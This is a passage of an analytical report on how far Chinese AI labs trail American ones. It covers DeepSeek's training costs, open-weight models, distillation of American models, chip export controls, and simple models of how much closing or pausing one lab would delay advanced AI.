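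Epoch AI's data allow a check that doesn't depend on dollar costs. Epoch estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 27 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about eight times as much as V3's 3.4 × 10^24. V3 scored 132.3 on Epoch's ECI, between the June 2024 version of Sonnet at 130.0 and the October version at 133.6. V3 was not clearly worse on this index, so it looks somewhat better than Amodei's trend. But Sonnet was better at real programming, even by DeepSeek's own figures, solving 51% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified compared with 42% for V3. The estimates are too rough to show whether V3 was on the trend or a little ahead of it, but neither would be close to a revolution in costs.

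Later releases also fit a general fall in costs better than a secret known only to DeepSeek. Within a year, Alibaba and Moonshot had built models that scored higher than R1 with about as much compute. OpenAI, a leading American developer, also used about that much for gpt-oss-120b, which scored slightly lower than DeepSeek's updated R1, though OpenAI may not have tried very hard because it had GPT-5 to sell. Some of these developers presumably used what DeepSeek had published, so their success isn't independent evidence of what would have happened without DeepSeek.

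Amodei's prediction about competition in reasoning models has held up less well. He said that several companies could build good ones only because the method was new and still cheap to apply, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" once everyone spent more on it. Chinese labs have stayed competitive since then. In late 2026 they were still about six or seven months behind, roughly the average gap for 2023 to 2025.

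Amodei may also have undervalued R1, which he called much less interesting than V3 as a piece of engineering. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a reader cited ARC Prize's opinion that R1-Zero was significantly more important than R1, and asked whether the big labs had already known how to do it. Nobody outside those labs knows for certain, though OpenAI must have had some working method, because it had already released o1. The R1 paper had a large effect outside the big labs. A researcher told Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models might owe something to R1. Amodei runs a competitor and was writing to defend export controls on chips, so he had little reason to discuss that effect at length.

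### How far open models trail closed ones

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of three months, or about seven ECI points. Epoch's average since January 2026 is four months, or eight points. The increase is too small to show that open models are falling further behind, especially since Epoch revised the index in between.

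Three months is much shorter than the seven-month average for Chinese models, partly because not all open models are Chinese. Before DeepSeek, the strongest open models often came from Meta. Its Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, scored 128.1, less than half a point below GPT-4o's score from May. Meta used about 38 × 10^24 FLOP to train it. Five months later, DeepSeek beat Llama's score with less than a tenth of the compute. Since 2025, the best open models have mostly been Chinese.

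At its pace up to the end of 2025, the frontier took about six months to gain eight points, so the four-month figure probably makes open models look closer than they are. Epoch compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Stronger models came out in between, but in early March 2026, seven months after GPT-5, the best of them was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which was still slightly less than eight points above GPT-5.

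### More Chinese labs near the front, and some keeping their weights

DeepSeek is now one of several companies near the front in China. In Epoch's data from October 2025, DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 139.6, Alibaba's Qwen3 from September scored 135.5, and Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July, scored 134.8. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max 150.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 149.9. The differences between these three are much smaller than the uncertainty in each score.

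R1 also encouraged other Chinese companies to publish their weights. According to Epoch AI, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models when it released ERNIE 4.5, and cited DeepSeek as one reason.

Publishing a model has a commercial cost, because other companies can then sell access to it. Epoch, for example, tested DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai models through the hosting companies Fireworks and Together. A lab that depends on its models for income may well prefer to keep that business. Epoch wrote in April 2026 that Alibaba seemed to be moving further towards closed releases. Alibaba had already kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max in September of that year, while publishing other models.

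Meta changed course more sharply. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued for open models in a July 2024 essay. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch lists as available only through an online service, though Meta apparently planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. Labs have gone back and forth on releasing open models, so a few closed releases are not good evidence of a general retreat. In October 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, was also among the strongest Chinese models, open or closed.

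### Why nobody can recall a published model

A company that runs a model only on its own computers can change it or switch it off. If it finds that people are using the model to plan attacks, it can block their accounts or add a filter for all users the same day. Once it has published the weights, other people can run exact copies without its permission or knowledge. It can take down the download page and publish a safer version, but the old copies still work. A licence may forbid some uses, as DeepSeek's did for V3, but a determined person who has the file can ignore it.

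The safeguards are also easier to avoid. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 was moderately safe, about the same as GPT-4o, and much safer with the company's "risk control system", which works alongside the model. People who run R1 on their own machines can leave that system out. DeepSeek also warned that further training of a public model could weaken its built-in protections.

The best published model therefore sets a minimum capability available to anyone with suitable computers, and this minimum can rise but not fall. When Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, the minimum on ECI was 151.6, slightly above GPT-5, which had been the best model in the world the previous August. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5 that day, people could still have used a model about as capable. If Moonshot had not published K2.6, they could have used V4 Pro, which CAISI judged about as capable as GPT-5.

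"Available to anyone" is a slight exaggeration, because the largest models need a server with many chips. Most people would have to rent one or use a hosting company, which could refuse to serve them. DeepSeek also published much smaller, weaker models trained on R1's outputs. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and can run on a laptop.

If the leading labs all stopped publishing, the minimum would stop rising, though everything already published would remain available. The lag between open and closed models would then grow by about a month every month while the closed frontier kept advancing, even if the gap between the best Chinese and American models stayed the same.

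## How much do Chinese labs depend on American progress?

Chinese labs were six or seven months behind American labs at the end of 2026, and they had American help staying that close. They trained on the outputs of American models, copied American methods and did much of their work on American chips. Estimates of how far behind they would be without this help come from modelling and are much less certain than estimates of the actual lag.

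The best-known estimate, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), is that differences in compute alone would put Chinese labs about 13 months behind, and that distillation closes half of that gap.

### From sixteen times the compute to thirteen months

According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the finding that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, from scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on R1's answers, that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the lag that Epoch and others measure.

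80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This fits the other figures if every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so 13 months makes 3.25 months per doubling, and the two doublings in a factor of four make 6.5 months. If R is the compute ratio and D is the factor by which distillation stretches a Chinese lab's compute, the calculation amounts to:

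lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(R ÷ D)

IFP's figures are R = 16 and D = 4. Without distillation, D is 1 and the lag is 13 months.

This estimate assumes that a doubling of compute helps a small lab as much as a large one, and that Chinese researchers are as good as American ones at turning compute into capability. It also assumes that both sides spend similar shares of their compute on research. OpenAI and Anthropic have many more customers than DeepSeek or Moonshot, and serving them takes chips, so the American advantage in research compute may be smaller than 16 to 1. Finally, it assumes that DeepSeek's experiments are a good guide to what a lab gains from a foreign model, but DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, while outsiders see much less of Claude's.

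The table changes one assumption at a time. The last two rows use Astral Codex Ten's conversion, in which a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years.

| Assumption | Lag without distillation | Months distillation recovers | Lag with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's figures | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| American labs have 10 times the compute | 10.8 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| American labs have 32 times the compute | 16.3 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
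| Distillation only doubles effective compute | 13 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| Distillation multiplies effective compute by eight | 13 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| A tenfold advantage is worth 12 months | 14.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| A tenfold advantage is worth 24 months | 28.9 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

The measured lag rules out some of these combinations, since 14 months is far more than any recent estimate. But it gives only the difference between the first two columns. If the true compute ratio is 10, a lag of 6.5 months leaves only 4.3 months to attribute to distillation. If a tenfold advantage is worth two years, Chinese labs have made up 22 months in some way.

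The match between IFP's result and the measured lag is therefore weaker support than it looks. It also holds only if distillation is the only way Chinese labs gain from following. ChinaTalk's article argues that they gain in other ways too, so the total benefit is larger than 6.5 months. For example, American labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments, which sellers often offer more widely some months later for perhaps a tenth of the price. A lab that waits can spend the savings elsewhere. But the same article's two-month adjustment for unreleased models makes the true lag eight or nine months. If the compute-only lag is 13 months, all forms of following together would then save only four or five months. For both of the article's adjustments to be right, the compute-only lag would have to be at least 15 months.

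Other figures for the compute ratio measure different things. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States about 74% of the world's high-end computing capacity. The United States therefore has at least about three times as much as China, and probably a good deal more, since other countries hold some of the rest. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Microsoft's yearly spending is four or five times Alibaba's, so IFP's sixteenfold gap may not apply to the richest Chinese companies.

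Saif Khan told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. This probably isn't independent confirmation of IFP's estimate, because Khan co-wrote IFP's report on automated research, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, and may well have been drawing on the same calculation. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies doubted that even very strict export controls could keep the United States more than about one to two years ahead. Anthropic has argued that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP's 13 months is at the low end of both ranges, though it assumes that Chinese labs keep their chips.

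### What a lab with a tenth of the compute can do

Anson Ho of Epoch AI asks how a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute could keep up. He finds that it could invent better methods faster, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each approach closes the gap only to the extent that it helps the lab with less compute more than its rivals.

Ho thinks that innovation, if anything, favours the labs with more compute. A shortage of chips does push researchers towards efficiency, as with DeepSeek's latent attention, but testing ideas also takes compute. Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer (the design behind nearly all language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

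Researchers certainly copy each other's advances. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although Google had published limited information. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1. Sometimes the most useful thing to learn from a competitor is that something can be done. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source who believes that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

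Ho nonetheless thinks copying can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would be improving in the meantime. American labs also learn from what Chinese labs publish.

He is more impressed by training on a rival's outputs, which he thinks could cut the compute needed several-fold. Part of the evidence comes from experiments that IFP also used, in which DeepSeek trained four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. The results show how much of R1's ability each model retained.

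| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH, like AIME, consists of competition mathematics problems. The smallest model still solved 84% of them, but on GPQA it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Epoch estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH but only severalfold on GPQA, so the savings depend a lot on the subject. The largest student scored three to nine points lower than R1 on every test, despite using almost as many parameters per token.

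Broader evidence also suggests that distillation brings savings, but smaller ones. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so its contribution was at most this large. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large models they were distilled from, and in head-to-head comparisons voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But small models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge, and distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks.

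Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by several times without closing it. IFP calculates that a factor of three to five corresponds to five to seven and a half months, so the two estimates roughly agree. However, both rely partly on the same R1 results, which concern much weaker models than a Chinese lab now needs to build.

### How much Chinese companies collected

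Developers often distil their own models to make them smaller and cheaper, and CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI sells tools for doing it. American companies object when a competitor breaks their terms of service by collecting their models' answers in bulk to build a rival product.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported such campaigns. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) called Anthropic's February 2026 report the most detailed. In it, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to ChinaTalk, about 13 million of these came from MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding.

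The numbers in Anthropic's September report were much larger. Hindustan Times reports that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. According to 80,000 Hours, Alibaba alone collected 151 million in three months, and ChinaTalk says the campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks. One company therefore seems to have accounted for about four-fifths of the total in both reports.

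The elevenfold increase between the reports could reflect more distillation, better detection or both. Anthropic decides which exchanges count as distillation, and it has an interest in the result because it wants Congress to outlaw distillation on this scale. The number of messages also doesn't measure how much a model improved. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, while around 4 billion are enough to distil R1. MiniMax therefore probably had enough data for the method to work, but the 4 billion figure is for transferring the abilities of a model from January 2025.

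Distillation has also spread well beyond the leading labs. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions and write code, companies building software to automate distillation, and officials encouraging it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Much of this concerns small models for particular jobs, so it is better evidence of how common distillation is than of how much it helps China's best models.

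### How much the countermeasures achieved

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect attempts to collect it. They have also moved to fix a weakness, discovered in August, that exposed some of the reasoning. Anthropic charges for requests even when Claude refuses them as suspected distillation. Since the spring, the two companies and Google have shared information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to a Bloomberg report described by Fudan University.

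Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and it expects the measures to cost 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. Anthropic can count only the distillation it notices, so some of the measured fall could come from distillers becoming harder to spot. It also expects distillers to find ways around the new safeguards.

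Even if the figures are right, the remaining messages could be useful. A 90% cut would reduce 180 million messages to 18 million, more than Anthropic counted in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.8 million. At about 7,700 tokens each, the average implied by Epoch's estimate for MiniMax, those would total nearly 14 billion tokens, over three times as many as it takes to distil R1. Distilling a model as strong as the latest Claude would presumably take more tokens than R1 does.

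Hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills better than others. In mathematics the reasoning is the valuable part, because the answer may be a single number. But Anthropic cannot hide the code that a customer pays Claude to write, and anyone can check code by running it. According to ChinaTalk's article, China has gained most from American models in coding, so the safeguards may be weakest there.

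### The case that distillation is oversold

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, agrees that distillation can help a lab catch up much faster, especially when the stronger model is far ahead. But in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, he argues that most of it is rather harmless. Developers often use many tokens from a strong model just to clean and refine data they already have, and several companies' models could do that. He considers the impact of the campaigns described in Anthropic's February report very mixed, although nobody outside the labs knows how much other use went undetected.

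According to Epoch, Lambert also points out that to reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and learns from its own mistakes. A lab can't replace this entirely with another model's answers, so it needs its own training environments and the compute to run them.

Hindustan Times' article draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, and distillers can pick up the resulting skills without repeating the trial and error. The article cites a study in which a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples written by the company's strongest model.

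The disagreement is over whether imitation can replace reinforcement learning. The Qwen results clearly show that it can replace a lot of it for competition mathematics. It probably replaces less for a task that takes hundreds of steps, because the student will make mistakes that its teacher never made, and examples of the teacher's work won't show it how to recover. Nobody has published an experiment on this at the scale of a leading model. Fist and colleagues want companies to disclose how much distillation and the other parts of training each contribute to progress, but no law requires them to.

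Others emphasise what Chinese labs have done themselves. War on the Rocks (2026) attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. It regards Moonshot's work on "agent swarming", in which many copies of a model share a task, as homegrown. China also has plenty of talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers, judged by papers at the conference NeurIPS, are of Chinese origin. Many of them work in the United States, but 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of those who study in China are staying there.

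A writer for the blog Interconnected who visited most of the leading Chinese labs complains that Americans treat an accusation against three companies as if it applied to all of China. The figures partly support this, since one company dominated the figures in each of Anthropic's reports. But Chinese labs publish most of their best models, so a lab that never used Claude can still learn from the models of labs that did.

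War on the Rocks concludes that stopping distillation "will slow, not stop" Chinese progress. IFP's estimate supports much the same conclusion, because if the lag grew from 6.5 months to 13 and then stayed there, Chinese labs would lose about half a year once and afterwards improve as fast as before. People on both sides can therefore agree that stopping distillation would slow Chinese labs while disagreeing about whether it would set them back two months or seven.

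The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady lag since early 2025 shows that Chinese labs are distilling American models. It reasons that independent innovation would make the gap vary more, while a cycle of copying and releasing would keep it at a few months. This is unconvincing because the lag varied quite a lot during 2025, from under three months to almost nine. Epoch also has a simpler explanation for a stable gap, which is that the ratio between the two countries' compute has probably not changed much. Chinese models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT are also weak evidence of distillation, because the internet is full of text written by those models and a lab could train on it unintentionally.

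### American chips in Chinese data centres

Distillation would help much less if Chinese labs had no good chips to train on, and most of their good chips are American. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle these chips.

In January 2026 the US government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, but Beijing, wanting to protect its own chip industry, told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it. Those companies instead legally bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used for games and design and fall just below the export limits.

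Smuggling is hard to measure. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in the summer of 2025 that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China since April. Prosecuted cases are smaller, and 80,000 Hours describes one network that moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Enforcement can reduce it. Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. The White House claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations discusses the claim in an interview with Froman (2026) and thinks China is becoming more dependent on American technology.

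Renting is the largest channel through which Chinese labs get American chips, and American rules long allowed it. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet to their 300 rented servers could have taken months.

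China can't easily replace these chips. It lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and it has trouble making the fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16% of the AI chips that Huawei, the country's leading designer, produced in 2026 used Chinese-made memory. The rest used stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of losing American chips. If Chinese labs lost two-thirds of their compute, the compute ratio between American and Chinese labs would rise from 16 to 48, and the lag would be about 18 months without distillation or 12 with it. China would keep the chips it already has, though, so the lag would grow gradually as American labs added more. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China depends much more on America, and would trail by four to five years if it could neither smuggle chips nor use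 American advances. But it expects a gap of one to two years even with that help, which is already more than anyone has recently measured.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Asian data centres have had more capacity than they can rent out since Washington tightened its rules on renting out chips in the autumn of 2026. This suggests the restrictions are having an effect, since Chinese companies would presumably have used those chips. DeepSeek is moving some of its work to Huawei's chips. On 16 November the US government announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the government could also revive its Affiliates Rule, paused until November, which extends trade restrictions to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has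 also threatened sanctions and blacklisting for distillation.

### What would settle the argument

American companies and officials are trying to stop distillation, which should help show how much Chinese labs depend on it. If distillation is worth 6.5 months, and Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped most of it, the lag should rise towards 13 months. If it matters as little as some sceptics think, the lag should stay near six or seven months.

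It will take a while to learn how much Chinese labs depend on American progress. A Chinese lab that lost access in October 2026 still has the data it collected before then, and its next model may already be in training. The lag also can't grow by more than a month per month, so it could not reach 13 months before about May 2027. Until then, we couldn't learn much from a nine-month lag, which Tom's Hardware suggests is possible, because the lag was almost that long in December 2025, when distillation was easier.

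The experiment also has a serious flaw, because the chip restrictions tightened at the same time. A longer lag could come from lost access or from the chip restrictions, and each side would claim it as evidence. Comparing skills could help separate the two causes. Anthropic's reports suggest that distillers collected mostly coding data, so losing access should hurt Chinese models more in agentic coding than in, say, mathematics, while a chip shortage should slow progress in everything. But hiding reasoning protects American models least in coding, so an unchanged lag there could mean that distillation never mattered much or that it never stopped.

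ByteDance may be a better comparison. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported instead that he thought copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but hardly ever overtake. Zhang admitted that the ban was making the company fall behind. This is probably the best evidence so far that distillation matters, because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm done by his own decision. ByteDance has more money than the start-ups and rents good chips abroad. If its models fall several months behind those of Moonshot and Alibaba in 2027 even though its access to compute has not worsened, people who doubt that distillation matters will struggle to explain why.

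## How can one developer's effect on the arrival date be calculated?

If following American labs saves Chinese labs half a year, then a leading lab speeds up other companies as well as itself. This makes it harder to calculate how much later a capability would arrive if that lab closed or paused. The simplest calculation treats every lab as if it worked alone, and another treats all labs as one large research effort. Both are easy to work through by hand, and real labs are somewhere between them. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

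### If each lab works alone

In the earliest-date model, each lab has its own arrival date, and nothing one lab does changes another's. The world gets the capability on the earliest of these dates. If the leader closes, the delay is its lead over the second lab:

delay = second lab's date − leader's date

Suppose the leader would build advanced AI in month 24 and the next lab in month 26. Closing the leader would delay advanced AI by two months, while closing any other lab would not change the date. If the leader paused instead, the delay would be the length of the pause or of the lead, whichever is shorter, because the second lab gets there first if the pause outlasts the lead. A six-month pause would therefore also cause a two-month delay.

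The dates aren't known in advance, though, and this uncertainty changes the answer. Suppose lab A is forecast to arrive in month 24 and lab B in month 26, each with a standard deviation of three months and independent errors. B then has about a one-in-three chance of arriving first. On average, closing A delays arrival by 2.9 months and closing B delays it by 0.9. So a lab that will probably arrive second still has some expected effect, and the leader's expected effect is larger than its expected lead of two months.

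One developer's effect shrinks quickly as the number of rivals grows. Among equally good labs with the same three-month uncertainty in their dates, closing one delays arrival by 1.7 months on average if there are two labs, 0.8 if there are three and 0.5 if there are four. These numbers are probably too high, because if the capability turns out to be harder than everyone thought, all the dates slip together, and the labs end up closer to each other than the uncertainty in each date suggests.

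This model suits thresholds that are only months away and labs that keep their methods secret. When a threshold is that close, the labs' next models are already in training, so a rival's new paper comes too late to help much. The model also gives a reasonable estimate of the effect of a short pause. Amodei describes the leading American labs as rarely more than a few months apart, so under this model, closing any one of them would delay the first arrival by a few months at most.

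### If labs share ideas

Over several years labs do learn from each other. In the shared-input model this happens so freely that only the industry's total research input matters, meaning all its researchers and research chips together. If I is the total input, then

pace of progress = k × I^λ

where k is a constant and λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace responds to input. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input makes progress only 41% faster, perhaps because labs repeat each other's experiments.

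Now remove a lab that supplies a share s of the input. The pace falls to (1 − s)^λ of what it was, so work that would have taken W months takes W divided by that number. The delay is the difference:

delay = W × [(1 − s)^(−λ) − 1]

Suppose a capability is 24 months away and four equal labs do all the research, so each supplies a quarter of the input. If one lab stops, the pace at λ = 0.5 falls to the square root of 0.75, or 87% of its old level. The remaining work then takes 27.7 months, a delay of about 3.7 months. At λ = 1, the pace falls to 75% and the work takes 32 months, a delay of eight months.

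These figures assume that the lab's researchers and chips leave the industry. Its rivals would more likely hire the researchers and rent the chips. If they absorb 80% of both, the industry loses only 5% of its input, and the delay at λ = 0.5 falls from 3.7 months to about 0.6. The share that rivals absorb therefore affects the delay more than the choice between the two values of λ does.

A pause delays advanced AI less than a closure does because the lab later resumes work. If the same lab stops for six months at λ = 0.5, the industry does 87% of its normal work in that time and falls about 0.8 months behind.

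| Illustration, with the capability 24 months away | Delay at λ = 0.5 | Delay at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab with 10% of the input closes | 1.3 months | 2.7 months |
| Lab with 25% closes | 3.7 months | 8 months |
| Lab with 40% closes | 7.0 months | 16 months |
| Lab with 25% closes, and rivals absorb 80% of its staff and chips | 0.6 months | 1.3 months |
| Lab with 25% pauses for six months | 0.8 months | 1.5 months |

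Real pauses may also stop only part of a lab's work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research after postponing its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, which will make up some of the delay. If a lab with a quarter of the industry's input stopped all work for six weeks, the industry would lose under six days at λ = 0.5, or under three days if the lab stopped only half of its research.

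A lab in third place has no effect in the earliest-date model when the dates are certain, but in the shared-input model it has the same effect as a leader of the same size. The leader's lead is the same whether the threshold is one year away or five, while the delay in the shared-input model is five times as long for a threshold five times as far off. The shared-input model is better for distant thresholds and for estimating what would have happened if a company had never existed, because ideas have had time to spread.

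When labs share some ideas but not all, the delays from losing the leader's lead and losing its ideas add up. Suppose there are four equally large labs, the leader is two months ahead, and each lab benefits half as much from a rival's research as from its own. The second lab then has 2.5 units of research input, one of its own and half a unit from each of its three rivals. If the leader closes, this falls to two units. At λ = 0.5, the second lab needs about 29 months to finish instead of 26. The leader would have finished in month 24, so the total delay is about five months, two from the lost lead and three from the lost ideas.

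### How good are the inputs?

Economists have used almost the same equation to ask whether AI research can speed itself up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard model of innovation that looks like this:

new improvements = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

R is research effort, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. If β is above zero, each improvement in efficiency makes a further 1% gain harder.

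The paper estimates the long-run return to research, λ divided by β, rather than λ alone. It does this by comparing how fast efficiency and effort grow. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the return is about one. That result fits both λ = β = 0.5 and λ = β = 1, so we can't use it to decide whether 3.7 months or eight is the better answer.

Even the estimated return of one is uncertain. The studies the paper cites put yearly progress in algorithms anywhere from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold, across all stages of training. If research effort has tripled every year, the return is between about 0.4 and 2.1.

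λ matters much less if the calculation allows for growth. The formula in the last section assumes that total input stays constant, but the paper estimates that staff at the leading labs have been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's AI chips by about 3.3-fold. Suppose total input triples every year and a lab that accounts for a quarter of it closes. The other labs take 3.1 months to reach the old total. They also make some progress in that time, so the industry is then further along than it was on the day the lab closed. The delay must therefore be less than 3.1 months, whatever λ is and however far away the threshold is.

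If input triples every year, the delay for a capability 24 months away is 2.1 months at λ = 0.5 and 2.8 months at λ = 1, instead of the 3.7 and 8 months given by the constant-input formula. The difference is much larger for distant thresholds. For a capability ten years away, with λ at 0.5, the constant-input formula gives a delay of more than 18 months, compared with 3.1 when input triples every year. Input probably can't triple every year for a decade, and the limit on the delay rises as growth slows. If input grows by 50% a year, the limit is 8.5 months. When input is growing, an early pause also delays arrival less than a late one, because the industry is working faster by the time it has to make up the loss. If the six-month pause in the table began two years before the threshold, it would delay arrival by about 0.3 months instead of 0.8.

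A second correction is that research on algorithms produces only part of the progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, and one lab's closing would not lead its rivals to shrink theirs. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year in training compute. They also estimate that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points when either compute or algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. At those rates, better algorithms add about seven points a year and larger runs nine or ten. The total is close to the 15.5 points a year that Epoch measured up to the end of 2025, which suggests the split is about right.

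If closing a lab slows only the algorithmic part, about two-fifths of the total, the 3.7-month delay falls to 1.4 months and the eight-month delay to 2.8. This assumes another lab's training runs are as large as the closed lab's. If the closed lab had the largest runs, the other labs would also need time to match them.

A lab's share of the input is harder to estimate than λ. Its total number of chips is a poor guide because many of them serve customers. Final training runs can also be a small part of research compute. In 2024 they took only about 10% of OpenAI's, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and experiments took the rest. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI systems that help with research, since outsiders have almost no data on that last item.

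Chips may also matter more than staff. By one estimate in the paper, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If spending reflects how much each input contributes, chips count for about twice as much as staff. In the example with a quarter-share lab and λ = 0.5, the delay would be 2.4 months if rivals hired all the lab's staff but got none of its chips, and 1.2 months if they got all the chips but none of the staff. This assumes that staff and chips can partly replace each other, but the one study the paper cites on that question was inconclusive.

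### What do the models leave out?

Both models assume the other labs would continue at their old speed, apart from any staff and chips they take over. But a lab's presence may make its rivals work faster. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, some advances have come from competition to build more powerful models. Mowshowitz similarly accuses Anthropic of making others race by racing itself.

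If that is right, a closure would let the other developers slow their research, and the models understate the delay. If rivals, who supply the other three-quarters of the input, cut their research by a tenth when the leader closed, the delay at λ = 0.5 would rise from 3.7 months to 5.2. However, rivals might spend more to win the closed company's customers. If they raised their research by a tenth, the delay would fall to 2.4 months. With several strong labs still competing, competitive pressure would probably not ease much.

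A successful lab can also attract money to the whole industry. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate when he wrote in 2026. He estimates that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. More revenue pays for more compute, which produces better models and still more revenue.

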